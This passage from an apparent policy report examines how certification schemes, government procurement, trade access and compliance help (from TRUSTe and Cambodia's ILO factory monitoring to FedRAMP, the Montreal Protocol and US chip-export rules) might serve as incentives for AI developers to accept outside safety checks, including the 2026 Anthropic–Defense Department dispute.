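TRUSTe had little reason to turn companies away, since they paid it up to $7,999 a year. It revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In its reply to the research, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Its rules also covered privacy policies and did not forbid frequent emails, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But the FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, settled a complaint that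 between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks it had promised.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the data were untrustworthy, although these numbers are too small to rule out luck. Its more detailed checks on applicants left it with a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and then closed the programme to new applicants.

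Penalties protect honest members' income as well as the public. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and buyers would pay $10 more for a careful company's product than for a careless one's. Buyers can't tell which companies are careful, but they know how many of each kind hold the badge.

| Careful companies with the badge | Careless companies with the badge | Chance that a badge holder is careful | Chance that a company without the badge is careful | What the badge is worth |
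|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | $6.00 |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% | $2.40 |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | nothing |

If the certifier expelled enough careless members to move from the second row to the first, each careful member's premium would rise by $3.60, even though that member had changed nothing. But the certifier loses a fee with each expulsion, so it may need outside pressure to expel them.

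### What happens when governments buy certified products

A government can create large demand for a certificate by changing what it buys. The US Environmental Protection Agency launched the ENERGY STAR label for energy-efficient computers in 1992. The following year, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met its requirements. The label was voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignored it risked losing one of the world's largest computer buyers.

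Demand from a large buyer made the label valuable long before its checks were reliable. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, submitted 20 fake products under the names of fake companies. It obtained certification for 15 of them, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. From 2011, manufacturers had to have their products tested in approved laboratories and certified by an outside body.

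Public purchasing can also influence private buyers. Simcoe and Toffel, in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly construction. Simcoe and Toffel found that private developers, who were exempt from the requirement, used the standard more in these cities than in similar cities without such a rule.

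The researchers also found that more local building professionals acquired expertise in the standard. An architect who learns to design a certified library can use the same knowledge for a private office block, which makes certification easier for the next developer. Cities that adopt green rules may already have greener residents, so the researchers used several statistical methods to separate the effect of the rule from local tastes. In AI, public contracts could pay for the first trained auditors and testing tools, which banks and hospitals could then use at a lower cost.

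A 2020 study by Wen and Lee, which the World Bank includes, offers some further evidence. It found that Chinese manufacturers with environmental labels earned higher returns on their assets, and that green government purchasing increased the gain.

### FedRAMP and CMMC: paying for a ticket to sell

Two American security schemes make certification a condition of selling to the government. FedRAMP covers cloud services for federal agencies. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, covers defence contractors and has three levels. Level 2 is for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information.

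| | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors check | 323 security controls for a service of moderate sensitivity | 110 security requirements |
| Who checks | An independent assessor that the company hires, then a government agency | An independent assessor that the company hires; for some contracts, the company itself |
| How often | Every year, with monthly security reports | Every three years, with a signed statement each year |
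| Scale | Roughly 350 authorised services by the end of 2024 | About 76,600 companies expected to need an outside assessment |

The Government Accountability Office reported in January 2024 that estimates of FedRAMP's cost varied widely, partly because agencies did not track costs consistently. Companies traditionally needed an agency to sponsor their application, so a newcomer had to find an agency willing to be its customer before it could sell to the government. A redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, replaces some paperwork with automated checks and lets companies apply without a sponsor.

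The Defense Department estimated in its 2024 CMMC rule that an outside Level 2 assessment costs a small company about $105,000 over three years. This excludes the cost of the security measures, which earlier contracts already required. A company that earns a 10% profit on its defence sales needs about $350,000 of them a year to pay for the assessment alone, so a small machine shop that sells less than that to the military would lose money by becoming certified.

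The department is phasing the requirement in over three years. From 10 November 2025, new contracts could require companies to assess themselves. Only a few hundred companies had passed an outside Level 2 assessment by then. Under the rule, outside assessments become a normal condition of contracts involving sensitive information from 10 November 2026. The highest level follows a year later, and the condition applies to all relevant contracts from November 2028. On that timetable, the main requirement was less than a month old in early December 2026, too recent to show whether it improves security or drives small suppliers away.

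These certificates are a condition of market access, so every bidder has one and no company can charge a lasting premium for it. Certification may still bring a temporary premium. If only three of ten suppliers are certified when the rule takes effect, those three face little competition and can charge the government more until the others catch up, which rewards companies that join early.

A member that breaks the rules and loses its premium can still sell at the ordinary price, but one that loses its ticket can't sell at all to buyers that require it. A defence contractor that signs a false yearly statement of compliance may also have to pay damages under the False Claims Act of several times what the government lost. The threat of losing sales is weaker if buyers make exceptions, as federal agencies did when they used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised.

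### When certification covers its cost

Suppose a government's contracts for certified AI services produce a total profit of $60 million a year before compliance costs. The certified companies share it equally, and each spends $5 million a year to stay certified. If any company can obtain the certificate, companies keep joining until there are twelve, and each spends its entire $5 million share on compliance. If only six companies can meet the standard, each makes $5 million a year after compliance costs. A company would lose that profit if the government expelled it, so it has a reason to follow the rules.

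The six certified companies' gain depends on the government treating them differently from the rest. If officials also bought from six uncertified companies on the same terms, each certified company's share would fall to $5 million and its gain would disappear, while the uncertified companies would keep their whole share. The contracts must also be large enough. If the total profit were $20 million, each of the six would earn about $3.3 million and spend $5 million, and companies would leave until only four remained, even if the certificate were rigorous.

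Unlike the coffee industry, frontier AI is limited to the very few companies that can afford to train a frontier model, so a certificate for those developers would be unlikely to attract too many members. If the certificate were also open to the thousands of companies that build products on other developers' models, it could attract far more members than buyers needed, unless the standard was hard to meet.

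## Records of other industries: market access and help with compliance

In 1999 the United States offered to let Cambodia's clothing industry sell more to the American market if working conditions improved, and it paid most of the cost of outside inspections. The agreement combined market access, verification and help with compliance, so it is closer than a coffee label to the bargain that governments could offer AI developers. Inspectors also recorded the results for each factory.

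### How Cambodia earned larger export quotas

For decades, rich countries set quotas on the clothes they imported from developing countries. Cambodia's industry was too new to be covered, and its clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly $500 million in 1998. American manufacturers then demanded limits, while American labour groups complained of abuses in the factories. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski 2005) describes how the American and Cambodian governments responded with a single agreement. It limited American imports of the twelve largest categories of Cambodian clothing, but the limits would rise faster if factories substantially complied with labour law. Polaski writes as an insider, having chaired the American delegation at some of the labour talks.

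The limits rose by 6% a year whatever the conditions in the factories. Cambodia received an additional 9% for 2002 as a labour bonus, according to USTR's *U.S.-Cambodian Textile Agreement Links Increasing Trade with Improving Workers’ Rights* (2002), a press release from the American government's trade office. If the limit on one type of shirt had been a million the year before, Cambodia could export 60,000 more under the normal increase and another 90,000 under the bonus.

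The bonus was 9% for each year from 2000 to 2002, 12% for 2003 and 18%, the maximum, for 2004. Each award depended on recent progress, so the United States could refuse the next bonus if results were poor. Under most trade deals with labour conditions, governments grant the privilege first and threaten to withdraw it later. Polaski argues that they seldom carry out that threat, because withdrawal disrupts trade that has already begun.

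Cambodian manufacturers thought the reward was too small. In The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia*, the president of their association calls 9% "not a worthwhile increase" and says they had hoped for 30%. Polaski values the 2002 bonus at $56.4 million of exports, or about $280,000 for each of some 200 factories. At a hypothetical profit margin of 5%, a factory would earn about $14,000 from the bonus, and would have to pay for safer machines and correct overtime wages out of that.

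Inspections added little to the cost. Cambodian labour inspectors earned about $28 a month, less than the $45 minimum wage in the factories they visited, and they often took bribes. The two governments therefore turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, which had never inspected factories before. It hired eight Cambodian monitors and paid them enough that they would not want to risk their jobs for a bribe. The budget for the first three years was $1.4 million, or about $2,300 per factory each year, while private inspections in the region could cost $10,000. The American government paid $1 million of the budget and the manufacturers' association paid $200,000. Because of delays, the ILO had no results when the American government awarded the first two bonuses.

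### Why factories admitted the inspectors

At first, factories could choose whether to let the monitors in, but the bonus quota went to the country as a whole. A factory could therefore refuse inspection, spend nothing on improvements and still share the quota its rivals had earned. The Cambodian government ended this in March 2001 by reserving export quota for factories that registered with the programme. Nearly all exporters then registered, according to *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries* (Robertson, 2020).

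That market access condition got factories to participate but did not ensure that they complied. A registered factory could keep exporting regardless of what the monitors found, and one factory's bad record barely affected the national bonus.

Publicity put more pressure on individual factories. After its first visit to a group of factories, the ILO published only their combined results and gave each factory a list of suggested corrections. The monitors returned some months later, and the next report named every factory and the problems it had not fixed. Foreign clothing brands could then move their orders. Nike had left Cambodia after a BBC programme about apparent child labour at one of its suppliers, and returned once the ILO had begun reporting.

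The programme also helped factories comply by adding training for managers and workers in 2004 and a formal advisory service in 2008. American officials and the ILO helped Cambodia write missing labour regulations and set up an arbitration council, which resolved 85% of the 28 disputes it heard in its first ten months.

A trusted inspection can save a company money by replacing several others. The number of buyers that had stopped running their own audits grew from 6 to 31 between 2006 and 2010, according to *Monitoring in the Dark* (Stanford Law School and Worker Rights Consortium, 2013). An AI developer facing separate tests in several countries might value one test that they all accepted for the same reason.

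### What changed inside the factories

By mid-2004, the ILO had published results for 121 factories that its monitors had visited at least twice. Polaski tabulated how the factories had responded to the suggestions.

| Area | Nothing to fix, or fixed everything | Fixed some problems | Fixed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 35 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 52 | 26 | 43 |
| Health and safety | 0 | 117 | 4 |
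| Freedom to form unions | 24 | 67 | 30 |

Almost every factory improved something, but a third changed nothing about excessive hours, perhaps because overtime helps them deliver orders on time. No factory fully met the health and safety rules. Because the programme covered the whole export industry, the table has no comparison group and can't show how many of these problems factories would have fixed without it.

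A later change provides a better test of one part of the programme, the public naming of factories. The programme stopped this in November 2006 under pressure from the factories. In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, Ang, Brown and colleagues used records of 1,154 inspections, each covering about 405 requirements, to compare compliance before and after. While the programme named factories, average compliance was 82.5% at first visits and 84.8% at second visits. Afterwards it was 88.3% at first visits and 88.4% at second visits, so compliance was higher but had almost stopped improving between visits.

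Factories that entered the programme later may have had fewer easy problems left to fix. Ang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, limited to June 2006 to May 2007, that allowed for lasting differences between factories. Factories were still more likely to correct a problem by their second visit while the programme was naming offenders, but the effect had disappeared by the third visit. The quotas had ended before this period, so the loss of the quota bonus cannot explain the difference.

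Compliance was also about four percentage points higher at factories whose main customer published reports on its social responsibility. After naming stopped, these factories kept improving, but more slowly. Compliance at the other factories fell but stayed above its original level.

### After the quotas ended

The worldwide quota system expired at the end of 2004, ending the reward that had started the programme. Factories could no longer earn quota by maintaining better conditions, but Robertson reports that they rarely reversed improvements, especially costly ones. A factory that has already installed ventilation saves little by removing it. Developers might similarly keep security equipment after a contract ends, but they could easily stop paying for yearly tests.

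Cambodia's exports to the United States kept growing, but the United States and other importers still restricted clothing from China until 2007 and from Vietnam until 2008, which protected Cambodia from two large competitors. The growth therefore does not prove, as some people thought, that buyers would pay for good conditions. *Monitoring in the Dark*, written with a labour-rights group, attributes the industry's success mainly to some of the lowest wages in the world. It found that real wages and job security fell during the programme's first eleven years, and that the monitors never saw the smaller workshops that filled some of the exporters' orders.

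Better conditions seem to have helped factories keep customers more than win them. *Does Better Labour Standard Compliance Pay* uses survey data from Cambodian factories and concludes that factories had to comply to supply buyers who cared about their own reputation. But compliance alone did not attract those buyers, who chose suppliers on price, quality and delivery time. Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2013), in *Is there an Efficiency Case for International Labor Standards*, found that factories that improved compliance were more likely to survive. Compliance may not be the cause, however, because an owner who expects to close may not bother to improve. The same doubt applies to the Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001.

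Better Work, the international programme that grew out of the Cambodian one, reported that progress slowed from 2010, even at factories whose buyers cared about their reputations. The Cambodian programme resumed naming factories in 2013. *Lights On* (Robertson 2020) compared 21 critical requirements with other requirements and found that compliance with the critical ones rose after the naming resumed. The worst factories did not improve more than the rest, so publicity may have had the least effect where conditions were poorest.

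The programme has continued for more than twenty years since the quotas ended. It carried out 421 assessments of garment factories in 2025, according to Better Work's *Reports and Publications*. In June 2026 its advisory committee noted high compliance on child and forced labour but still named health and safety as a priority (Better Factories Cambodia, 2026). A wide range of funders has helped the programme to last. UN News (2025) reported that the American government's funding cuts in 2025 hurt the sister programmes in Haiti and Jordan, which had depended almost entirely on that money, but not the others.

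### The Montreal Protocol: a trade ban and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 offered market access and financial help to countries rather than companies. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in fridges and spray cans. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to non-members in 1993. They later banned imports from non-members of fridges, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it obeyed the same limits as members.

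The bans affected companies through their export sales. South Korea at first expanded its production of CFCs for its export industries. Duncan Brack's 1996 study of the treaty's trade rules describes how the prospect of losing Western markets changed the country's position, and South Korea joined in 1992. A fridge maker in a non-member country would have lost foreign customers even if its government had no objection to CFCs. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank, which gave them more reason to join. A climate club is meant to grow in the same way.

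Members also considered a ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but dropped it as impractical. A customs officer can find CFCs in a fridge but cannot tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with them. A market access condition for AI has the same limitation when a rule concerns the developer's conduct, such as how it protects its model's weights, rather than the finished model.

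The trade ban alone did not persuade China and India to join the original treaty. They had little historical responsibility for the damage and expected their demand for fridges to grow. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits, so the fund doesn't fully explain why the two joined, but this is still unusually good evidence that help can bring in members who would otherwise have refused.

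The fund's money went largely to individual factories through United Nations agencies and the World Bank. Its rules tried to avoid paying for things that companies would have done anyway:

- It covered only the extra cost of switching chemicals. If new equipment cost a fridge maker $1 million, but $300,000 of that was for a larger production line, the fund would pay at most $700,000.
- It reduced grants to factories with owners from rich countries, in proportion to the foreign share.
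- It refused to convert production capacity installed after July 1995, so nobody could build a CFC-based factory in order to receive a grant for changing it.

The fund tied its payments for chemical plants to results. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million in instalments to shut down its CFC production over about a decade, with yearly checks on output.

These incentives did not stop all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen since 2012. Measurements from Korea and Japan later showed that about 40–60% of the increase came from eastern China, where some makers of insulating foam were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. They could sell their foam within China, so a ban on trade with non-members gave them no reason to stop. Emissions fell again after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. Governments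 caught this violation because distant instruments can detect CFC-11 in the air, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

### Trusted traders who could not see the benefit

Customs agencies can offer companies faster border crossings at little cost to the treasury. Two months after the attacks of September 2001, the US customs service started the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT). Importers, carriers and other companies agree to secure their supply chains and to let officials check them. In return, customs promises to inspect their cargo less often and to put it at the front of the queue when it does inspect. The EU has offered similar benefits since 2008 to companies it certifies as Authorised Economic Operators.

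The value of this promise depends on how much a company ships. Suppose customs inspects 5% of ordinary containers and 2% of members' containers, and each inspection costs the importer $1,000 in fees and delay. By joining, an importer of 1,000 containers a year saves $30,000 a year on inspections, and an importer of 10,000 saves $300,000. If meeting the security standard costs each of them $50,000 a year, only the larger importer gains from joining.

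Members also need to know they are receiving the benefit. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office examined the data that the US customs service had used since 2012 to compare members with non-members. In a preliminary analysis, the office found that members' shipments did not consistently have fewer inspections or shorter waits. Customs officials then said the data were unreliable. The office concluded that the customs service could not be sure members had received the benefits it advertised.

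Members' opinions were mixed. In a 2007 survey by the University of Virginia, about a third said the benefits outweighed the costs and about a quarter said the two were roughly equal, while many others thought it was too early to tell. People who had decided not to join, or had left, would probably have been less favourable. The EU's Court of Auditors called the European programme "solid" but its implementation "uneven" in the title of a 2023 report.

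Fewer inspections are also a risky reward, because they make cheating easier. A 2005 audit found that the US programme was already reducing scrutiny of importers whose paperwork it had approved, although officials had verified the security of only about a tenth of members. In the first model above, halving the chance of penalising a cheat more than doubled the penalty needed to deter cheating. A government that rewarded certified AI developers with faster approval could avoid this problem by moving them up the queue for the same test instead of shortening the test. It would also have to record the waiting times of members and non-members from the start, or members could not tell whether joining had helped.

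### When a large market's rules spread abroad

A large market's rules can influence companies far outside its borders, even without an international agreement. In 2012 the law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the city where the EU makes many of its rules. She argued that companies will follow one market's rules worldwide when five conditions hold.

| Condition | Why it matters | Data protection in the EU |
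|---|---|---|
| A large market | Companies lose too much by leaving | About 450 million people |
| The capacity to regulate | Officials must be able to write rules and punish violations | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Strict rules | A product that meets them will usually be legal elsewhere | Stricter than US federal law |
| Buyers who cannot move | A company cannot escape by relocating its own offices | The law protects people in the EU wherever the company is based |
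| Products that are costly to split | Selling one version everywhere is cheaper than selling two | Depends on the service |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, satisfied the first four conditions fairly well, and companies' responses differed mainly because of the fifth. Microsoft extended the law's main rights, such as the right to see and delete personal data, to its consumers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, and the new law therefore did not cover them. Facebook could separate these users by changing a legal document, without building a second social network.

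Some companies left the European market rather than comply with the GDPR. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers, who brought them little revenue. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists estimated in 2022 that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared probably earned so little that even a modest compliance cost exceeded their value.

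The law also changed behaviour outside Europe. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law took effect and six months after. Websites sharply reduced their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertising and tracking services, including those websites the law did not cover. A website owner may have changed a shared template for everyone, or an advertising company may have changed its service for all its customers.

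Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to AI in 2022, before the EU passed its AI Act. They forecast that at least some of the EU's rules would spread, and thought this most likely for large American technology companies selling systems classed as high-risk under the Act, such as software for selecting job applicants. They based this on the cost of maintaining separate versions for different markets.

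GovAI's count of delayed releases weakens the forecast because it suggests that developers have a cheaper option, which is to launch the same version later in Europe. Customers elsewhere then gain nothing from the European rules unless the developer also changes the model before its first release. The on-time launches of early 2026 don't show that developers now follow European rules elsewhere, because clearer European rules or quicker legal work could also explain them.

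### Help without a market reward

The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a simple cybersecurity standard, in 2014. It covers five basic protections against common cyberattacks: firewalls, secure settings, control over who has access, protection against malicious software and prompt updates. A company gets the ordinary certificate by answering a questionnaire that an outside assessor reviews, while the "Plus" version requires an assessor to test its systems. A small company pays a few hundred pounds for the ordinary certificate, and eligible small companies receive some free insurance.

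The protections themselves work. Researchers at Lancaster University checked 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the five controls would fully or partly block almost all of them. The British government reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. That figure is harder to interpret, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate and would have made fewer claims even without one.

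Despite the low price, few companies have joined. In a 2024 government survey, about 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme and about 3% said they followed it. Since 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate for some central government contracts that involve sensitive information, but most British businesses never bid for such contracts. A large private customer can have more influence. The wealth manager St. James's Place required the Plus certificate from more than 2,800 partner businesses and reported about 80% fewer security incidents than before, though other improvements may have contributed.

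The United States offers small employers free advice on workplace safety. A consultant visits, identifies hazards and suggests solutions, but does not issue fines. The employer must agree to correct serious hazards, and the consultant normally keeps the findings from the enforcement inspectors. This confidentiality encourages employers who fear punishment to ask for help, but it removes one way of catching those who break the rules.

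Evaluations in Washington State provide modest evidence that the advice reduces injuries. A 2003 study found no significant effect of consultation on workers' injury claims, though claims fell more at workplaces that had an enforcement inspection than at those that did not. A 2012 study of later years estimated that claims involving lost working time fell by about 25% more at fixed workplaces that had a consultation than at those that did not, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Employers ask for these visits, so those who received them may already have cared more about safety or may have sought help after a bad year for injuries.

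The evidence for compulsory inspections is stronger, because California randomly selected some of the workplaces it inspected. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that these inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The studies cover different states and employers, so they don't directly compare advice with enforcement, but they suggest that a government should not expect advice to replace inspections.

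### Assistance needs staff and up-to-date rules

The American security regimes that Mitch and colleagues compared for RAND all offer guidance, and in several the officials who check a company also advise it. Under the former programme for securing chemical plants, for example, government reviewers helped each site find measures that suited it. A university laboratory that stores dangerous chemicals on an open campus may need strict control of its doors, while a fence around the campus would be useless. Mitch and colleagues report that this flexibility let companies choose cheaper measures, but somebody had to review every plan.

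Guidance did not produce compliance where checks were rare. The US health department at first relied mainly on medical providers' own assessments of whether they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of providers, it found widespread violations. Small providers also reported that they lacked the expertise to complete the required risk assessment, even though the department provided templates.

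The department had too few people to do much more. Its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered only 60, while complaints and data breaches increased. The law covers more than a million organisations, so each of those 60 investigators would have been responsible for over 16,000 of them. A regime for frontier AI would have only a few members, so it could supervise them closely, but it would have to compete with them for the same scarce experts.

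Poor tools and old guidance can also mislead the companies they are meant to help. Independent tests found that some scanners used to check shops' payment systems missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies received certificates. Officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, and some plant operators considered it irrelevant. The chemical programme then lost its legal authority in 2023. AI models change much faster than chemical plants, so guidance for their developers could become outdated within months.

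### Did help bring in new companies?

Help with compliance is wasted as an incentive to join if it goes to companies that would have complied anyway. Suppose a government gives 100 companies £2,000 each towards certification, and 80 of them would have become certified without it. The government has spent £200,000 to gain 20 members, or £10,000 for each. The other 80 may still use the money well, but their membership is not evidence that the grant worked.

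By this measure, the Montreal fund has the best record, because two large countries joined only after the others had agreed to pay. In Cambodia, nearly all exporters registered when the government tied quota to registration, and the training came later. The advice may still have helped them improve after they registered. Robertson cites a 2015 survey in which workers reported more improvement at factories that used the programme's services, but managers who were more willing to improve may also have been more likely to use them. The available comparisons for Cyber Essentials and workplace consultation don't show how many companies would have taken the same precautions on their own.

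A government could reserve help for companies that have failed an assessment, which would exclude those already compliant. But companies might then delay improvements to qualify. The Montreal fund's cut-off date suggests that the government could prevent this by paying only to fix weaknesses that existed before it announced the help.

Frontier developers can usually afford consultants and auditors, so a cash grant would probably attract few of them. Help they cannot buy may be worth more to them. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the American government could share intelligence about attackers, have its security teams test developers' defences and give developers access to its programmes for vetting staff. A smaller developer with no security team might still need the money.

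## What governments offer AI developers: contracts, chip exports, testing help and legal relief

Cambodian clothing factories and Korean fridge makers knew what they had to do to keep selling abroad. Governments now offer AI developers contracts, chips, testing and legal protection, but seldom make these benefits depend on outside safety checks.

### What US agencies require when they buy AI

Two sets of rules apply to most civilian purchases of AI by the US government. The White House budget office issued the first in April 2025. An agency that wants to use AI for a decision with serious consequences, such as whether someone receives benefits, must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. Its contracts must protect the government's data and make it easy to change suppliers. The second comes from an order President Trump signed in July 2025, which limits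 agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under guidance from December 2025, a supplier can show that its model meets these requirements mostly with documents, such as a description of the model and an acceptable use policy.

Neither set offers a supplier a higher price or preference over its rivals for having an outside body verify that its model is safe. A cloud service usually needs FedRAMP authorisation, but this covers the service's security, not how the model behaves.

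Developers have been willing to give up revenue to supply the government. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered its model, Claude, to all three branches of government for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. The companies presumably hoped that officials would get used to their products and pay full price later. A 10% premium would add almost nothing to contracts this small, so a government that wanted to reward verified safety would have to reserve its later, full-price contracts for certified companies.

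Some states also attach conditions to their contracts. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that California now requires companies seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil-rights violations and harmful content. This condition governs market access and does not earn suppliers a premium.

### What government contracts are worth to a leading developer

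In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's contract was for two years, so it could have brought in about $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion a year the company was taking in by February 2026. Researchers at the Brookings Institution put all federal commitments under AI contracts at about $675 million in August 2023. Even if one developer had received that entire sum in a single year, it would have been less than 5% of $14 billion.

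A contract of this size could easily pay for an audit costing a few million dollars, but it might not make up for a delay. If a company with $14 billion in annual revenue waited a month for test results and lost 3% of that month's sales, the delay would cost it about $35 million, or a third of what the contract brings in each year. If it waited that long for several models a year, the delays could cost more than the contract brought in.

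Federal contracts could become a stronger incentive. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. If it spent 2% of that on frontier models and divided the money equally among four developers, each would receive about $500 million a year. Federal contracts can also influence other customers, particularly government contractors.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

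A large customer can also use its purchasing power to oppose a developer's safeguards. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept them. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic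 Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the government usually reserves the supply-chain risk label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

The department argues that a private supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military can carry out. It also feared that Anthropic might change Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Anthropic replies that it was open about its limits from the start. The company says in its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that it offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree. It argues that the government could have bought from someone else but instead punished it for disagreeing.

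The department had used two separate legal powers, so the dispute went to two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

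On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

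Anthropic kept its limits and gave up the contract. It might have done so on principle, to protect its reputation with other customers, or because little of its revenue was at stake, and this case doesn't show how much each reason mattered. The label put more than the contract at risk, because it also affects defence contractors that use Claude. If it drove away customers who supplied 5% of $14 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic would lose $700 million a year, seven times the contract's yearly value.

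Rivals can profit when a company refuses a government's terms. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) notes that OpenAI reached a new agreement with the department after its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The department may therefore have objected less to the limits than to a supplier's power to enforce them.

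In a governance regime that relies on public contracts, a member could lose business by keeping a safeguard. Governments could prevent this by agreeing in advance which safeguards a certified company may keep and writing them into every contract. A supplier would then not have to defend each safeguard alone against its largest customer.

### Advanced chips in return for security

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and American companies design most of these chips. The US government can therefore use export licences to decide which foreign companies get them, and on what terms.

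In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have rewarded security with access to chips. Close allies could buy freely, while China and other adversaries could buy almost none. Each of the roughly 120 countries in between could import about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. A company could exceed its country's limit by becoming a "validated end user", which required it to meet American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and to report on its chips. An approved company could install around 320,000 chips in one of these countries by the end of 2027, more than six times the ordinary limit for the whole country.

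The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. Any company that had started to improve its security to qualify lost the promised reward. The risk of such withdrawals makes companies reluctant to invest.

Later arrangements attached quite different conditions to access.

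| Arrangement | Main conditions | What outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China, August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips | Nothing about how buyers develop AI |
| Approvals for two Gulf companies, November 2025 | G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia meet security and reporting requirements | Security and reporting |
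| Sales of more powerful chips to China, January 2026 | Limits on volume, screening of customers and a 25% payment to the US government | An independent laboratory tests whether the chips stay within performance limits |

The August 2025 deal shows how valuable access is to the sellers. If a chip company sold $10 billion of chips in China at a 50% profit margin, it would still keep $3.5 billion after paying the government 15% of the sales. But the payment does not make anyone safer. The January 2026 rule involves independent testing, but the laboratory tests only the chip, not the models that the buyer trains on it.

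The Gulf approvals come closest to making market access conditional on security. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the government could refuse later licences if either company broke the terms. The terms cover protecting the chips from theft or diversion, but do not require the companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

Export permission is also a weak reward for American frontier developers, because they can buy chips at home without a licence. It matters to them mainly when they build data centres abroad, as OpenAI plans to do in Abu Dhabi. Foreign cloud companies and developers depend on it much more.

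### What the San Francisco Declaration adds

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI and chips. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared task.

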